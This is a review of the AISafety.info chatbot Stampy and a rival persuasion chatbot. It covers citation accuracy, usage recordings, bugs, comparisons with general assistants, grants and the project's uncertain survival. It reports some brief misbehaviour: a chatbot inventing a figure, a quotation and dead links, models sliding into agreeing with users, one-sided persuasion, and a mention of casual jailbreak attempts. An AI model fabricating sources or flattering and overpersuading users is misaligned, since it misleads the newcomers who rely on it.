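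Even at the best rate in that study, 12.3% of citations are wrong. If the errors are independent, an answer with five citations has a 48% chance of containing at least one bad one. In practice errors probably cluster in certain answers, so more answers would have none. A beginner can't tell which answers those are without opening the links, and Seo and colleagues note that users rarely do.

Readers can report mistakes through the team's form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, which asks for an email address, the original question, the generated answer and its citations. These details give the developers what they need to investigate, but they are a lot to ask of a casual visitor. A commenter on the December announcement suggested that people could tell the chatbot about a problem, and was told that the team logged everything but had no process for finding such complaints in the logs. The team also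 planned thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, partly to compare different prompts. The buttons would bring in many more responses, but a beginner who hasn't opened the sources can judge only whether an answer was clear and sounded right.

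## Use, comparisons and survival, 2024 to 2026

Few visitors send feedback, so the best evidence on how people use Stampy comes from screen recordings of their visits. In the summer of 2024, a contributor to the project went through all the recordings of the chatbot they could find, from early June to the beginning of August. The recordings came from Matomo, a web analytics service that can replay visitors' typing and mouse movements.

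The resulting review, *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, is informal. Only one person watched the recordings, and they kept no count of visits or questions and could not test whether visitors understood what they read. Much of the early use came from the project's own developers, and the reviewer took a while to notice that a different web address identified their tests. Some dropdown menus were missing from the recordings, which often made it hard to tell what a visitor was doing. The reviewer was also an insider who had helped fix the chatbot.

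### What visitors did

Many visitors scrolled a little and left. Some picked a suggested question and seemed to take the time to read the answer. Fewer went on to a second question, which was almost always another suggestion. The reviewer thought this showed very casual interest. That may be right, but visitors who got what they wanted from the first answer would also have left, and their recordings would look the same.

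The suggested questions lead to human-written answers, so many of the visitors who read something carefully were probably reading an editor's text. Their visits are weak evidence of how well the language model answers.

A smaller number of people who seemed new to alignment typed sincere questions of their own, some about technical ideas and others about how to start working in the field. One had to rephrase a question several times before Stampy addressed it. The reviewer wrote that the responses "all seem satisfactory to me", which is encouraging but weak evidence. The reviewer set no criteria, didn't mention checking the citations, and evidently knew the subject, so could easily follow compressed arguments that would lose a beginner.

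People also used Stampy in Spanish, Chinese and possibly a third language, and were apparently satisfied. Claude, the language model behind Stampy at the time, can answer in these languages without any help from the project. But the library is in English, so the links lead to English pages, and a visitor who needs the answer in Spanish may not be able to check it.

A few visitors tried to jailbreak the chatbot. It resisted these casual attempts, for which the reviewer gave the credit to Claude.

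### What went wrong

The reviewer traced nearly all of Stampy's strange replies to one bug. The software kept a summary of the conversation so far, which mistakenly included the question the user had just asked. Affected replies often began "Based on the sources provided" when there were no sources, which would mislead a beginner into thinking the answer had support. The reviewer had worked out a fix and hoped it was already in place or soon would be.

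Other failures were more obvious to the user. Two questions produced an error message, including one about whether AI will kill everyone. Another visitor asked why people expect future AI to be much smarter than humans and got no reply within a few minutes. The reviewer presumed that these were temporary technical problems, but they affected two of the most basic questions a newcomer could ask.

One human-written answer was a single bullet point and looked incomplete. Some references listed their authors twice. In one conversation, Claude finished its reply and then made up the user's next question. Visitors who typed a question also missed the human-written answer to it, a problem the site's later answer policy addresses.

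Stampy often told curious visitors that Anthropic had built it, and sometimes called itself Claude. The reviewer thought a better prompt might prevent this. But visitors have good reason to want to know about Anthropic's role, since it is one of the companies developing the technology whose risks Stampy explains. When one user asked whether Anthropic worked with the Stampy team, Stampy said it didn't know. A prepared answer about who runs Stampy and whose model it uses would serve visitors better than hiding Anthropic's name.

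The review doesn't show how many people used the chatbot, and the published traffic figures cover the whole website and predate the December 2023 prototype. In mid-2023, Steven Kaas told a reader of AISafety.info's funding application that the site had received 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days, but warned that this didn't indicate much about the longer term. Elsewhere that year, the team reported about 20,000 a month across the project's web addresses.

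### A rival built to persuade

In October 2025, Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* announced a chatbot with a different purpose. The title combines an abbreviation for existential risk with internet slang for converting someone to a belief. Samin had been discussing the danger of AI with people ranging from Uber drivers to the staff of members of parliament. Their questions usually showed which part of the argument they were missing, and Samin would explain that part. The chatbot was supposed to do the same. Its prompt contained carefully written material on why the problem is hard, and the chatbot asked users for their age and profession to tailor its explanations.

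In the online discussion that followed, Samin, comparing the new chatbot with Stampy, thought Stampy was good at returning human-written answers but performed poorly on very unusual questions. Samin also thought some of the new chatbot's answers were better than the human-written ones. The criticism about unusual questions is serious because the AISafety.info team had built Stampy largely to answer them.

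A contributor to AISafety.info replied that Stampy had become much better at them, especially in an open beta version, but admitted that its answers were too dense for the average person, and denser than those of Samin's chatbot. Neither the contributor nor Samin offered examples or test results, and both had a project to defend, so the admission is more informative than the claims of success. Density is also the more serious fault for beginners, who meet dense answers far more often than unanswerable questions. Short answers are evidently difficult for both projects. A designer who tried Samin's chatbot complained of getting a wall of text in reply to one short question, and Samin said they hadn't found a way to make the answers short and still valid.

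They also discussed whether a chatbot can be curious about the person using it. One commenter felt that Samin's site was trying to convince them of something, and this put them on guard. They suggested first asking people what they already believe, as in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The AISafety.info contributor liked the idea but said it was hard to carry out, because a language model pushed towards curiosity tends to start agreeing with the user, while one kept from agreeing tends to stick to whatever view is in its prompt. Stampy's developers hadn't solved this problem. The contributor thought that Samin's chatbot explained its case skilfully but didn't write as if it were trying to understand the user.

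### Linking to sources or changing minds

Samin had shared details of the new chatbot with the AISafety.info team but thought the approach didn't suit them. The team wanted a chatbot that could link to sources, whereas Samin wanted one that was persuasive and could give valid arguments in response to many different views.

There is a good case for Samin's aim. People who doubt that AI is dangerous usually have a particular reason, and a list of sources is little help if no document answers their objection in the form they have in mind. A sound argument can also do without a citation if the reader can follow each step.

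Arguments about AI rely partly on facts that readers can't work out for themselves, such as how existing systems behaved in a test or what researchers believe. An Effective Altruism Forum user called titotal tested Stampy and called it "a lying propaganda bot". It had given titotal a figure of 69% and a quotation, neither of which was in the paper it cited, and every link in that part of the conversation was dead.

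Samin replied that the chatbot did invent links, as a note on the page warned, but that users rarely asked about surveys and mostly discussed the arguments. The invented number was also similar to real survey results, and in the same conversation the chatbot had said that surveys don't show most machine learning researchers giving extinction even a moderate probability. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate deception, but it doesn't help a newcomer who receives the false quotation and doesn't know to ask again.

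Another commenter asked whether someone could automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines in the same way. Samin answered that the method depended on being right, but kept the prompt private out of concern that someone could change it to make the chatbot argue for anything, true or not. If that is possible, finding the chatbot convincing is poor evidence that its conclusion is true.

One user compared building advanced AI to playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and said this was reason enough to stop. The chatbot kept trying to convince the user that all six were loaded, which would make catastrophe certain. People who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree widely about how likely that is, and a beginner should learn this.

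Stampy's aim is better for beginners, since links at least give them a way to find out that an answer is wrong or disputed. But Stampy could start from the user's own objection, as Samin does, and still cite its sources. At present the user can choose a level of difficulty, which is a much cruder adjustment.

Samin's evidence that the chatbot worked was 24 ratings. After a message, the chatbot asked users how helpful it had been, on a scale from "Not at all" (0) to "Completely changed my mind" (10). The median was 5 and the average 4.46. The scale combines helpfulness with persuasion, so a reader who found the answer helpful but kept the same opinion has no obvious number to choose. One of the zeros came from someone who was already convinced. Some AI safety researchers had given positive ratings, which Samin found suspicious because they presumably hadn't changed their minds either. Samin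 worried mainly that the people who gave ratings might not be typical users.

A commenter suggested a better test, which they had used for newspaper articles and videos about AI risk. They asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they read or watched the material, and counted how many added AI or moved it up the list. Typical rates were between 30% and 65%. A test like this would show whether a chatbot changes beliefs, but not whether people can explain why AI might be dangerous. AISafety.info has published no comparable figures on either for Stampy.

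### General assistants that search the web

Stampy now also competes with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are much larger than Samin's chatbot. They can search the web and link to the pages they use. This removes much of the advantage Stampy had in 2023, when some people already expected plain GPT-4 to be good enough.

A common argument for Stampy was that language models know too little about alignment, a small and specialised field, and that searching a library makes up for this. A general assistant can also make up for it by searching the web. Most of Stampy's library came from public websites, so the assistant can find much of the same material. It can also look beyond the library, whereas Stampy couldn't browse new websites, as a reader of *AI Safety Chatbot* pointed out.

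Nobody seems to have published a test of Stampy and a general assistant on the same alignment questions. The closest is the McGill students' informal 2023 comparison of AlignmentSearch with GPT-4 and Bing, and all three systems have since changed.

Seo and colleagues found citation errors in models with web search, so a more careful specialised tool could still be useful. But Stampy generates its answers with the same kind of language model, and nobody has measured its error rate.

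Stampy's clearest remaining advantage is its human-written answers. Stampy can show the editor's text unchanged, while a general assistant may find the same page but will usually paraphrase it and may introduce a mistake. If the text is wrong, the team can correct it once for everyone. The suggested questions also help people who don't yet know what to ask, and visitors relied on them in the 2024 recordings.

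The generated answers are harder to justify. Someone with an unusual question would probably do at least as well with a good general assistant, especially if they want to keep discussing it. Stampy may still give better answers on some topics because it draws on a selected library, but no one has yet made the comparison.

### Grants, mostly for writing

By mid-2023, AISafety.info had received about $100,000 from two funders, all for its writing fellowships. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for another fellowship but had not accepted a larger application to pay for developers. The team was waiting to hear from Open Philanthropy.

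Lightspeed later increased its grant for "Stampy's AI Safety Info" from $75,000 to $99,000 and awarded a separate $97,000 for "Miles AI Safety Info". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which runs grant rounds mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists both awards alongside its own. The second award's name suggests the same website, and the money may have been for the developers, but the list gives no purpose.

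| Period | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-2023 | SHfHS | about $46,000 | Writing fellowships |
| By mid-2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | about $54,000 | Writing fellowships |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $99,000 | $75,000 for a writing fellowship, the rest not stated |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants ("Miles AI Safety Info") | $97,000 | Not stated |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $60,000 | General support |

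If the project received all of this money, the total was about $356,000. At least $175,000 was for writing, and no grant in the table was specifically for the chatbot.

The $60,000 in 2024 was a Speculation Grant, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund awards before its evaluators finish their work. The evaluators then recommended $47,000, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Under the fund's rules, a larger Speculation Grant replaces the recommendation, so the project was due $60,000 in total.

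The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that has worked on AISafety.info. It includes no grant to Stampy itself, though this doesn't show whether Stampy applied. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2023 to March 2024* report describes an earlier grant to the same nonprofit and counts AISafety.info among about 15 projects that the nonprofit had built, taken over, partnered with or maintained.

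### "Stampy is about to die"

In *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal on the donation site Every.org, the team wrote that "Stampy is about to die". The project, listed there as Stampy's AI Safety Info, had cut its spending from the usual $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was working with a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, which it expected to last three to four months, so it evidently hoped to return to its usual spending.

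One copy of the appeal shows $375 raised from five supporters, and a later one shows $395. That is about 1% of the goal and would cover two days at the reduced rate. One donor called Stampy important infrastructure, and another mainly praised Rob Miles's videos.

Even without more money, the team promised to finish a video with Miles and an improved chatbot "that MIRI is happy with". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has thought about these arguments for longer than almost anyone, so its staff could catch many errors in how Stampy presents them. But because MIRI is pessimistic, its approval would show little about whether Stampy treats other views fairly. It would also show little about whether beginners can follow the answers.

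With more money, the team wanted to make the chatbot "actually useful as an epistemic rationality assistant", one that helps people reason well about what to believe. That goal is closer to the curiosity that the contributor found missing in October 2025 than to summarising documents. The team also hoped to translate articles to help visitors who were already asking questions in other languages.

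There seems to be no public announcement that the team released the promised chatbot or that MIRI approved one. The beta version the contributor mentioned in October 2025 may have been part of this work, but nothing in the exchange connects it with MIRI.

The website could also outlast the chatbot. Finished articles cost little to keep online, while each answer from a chatbot like Stampy costs money to generate. Samin's chatbot stopped working for a time after its launch because it had run out of credit with its language model supplier.

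The October 2025 exchange is the latest dated evidence that Stampy was running, since the contributor linked to it and invited people to try the beta. AISafety.info was still publishing in February 2026, when it released an article on representation theorems, a topic in decision theory. The site's undated explanation of the chatbot describes it as a working part of the site. It is unconfirmed whether Stampy is still answering questions in December 2026.
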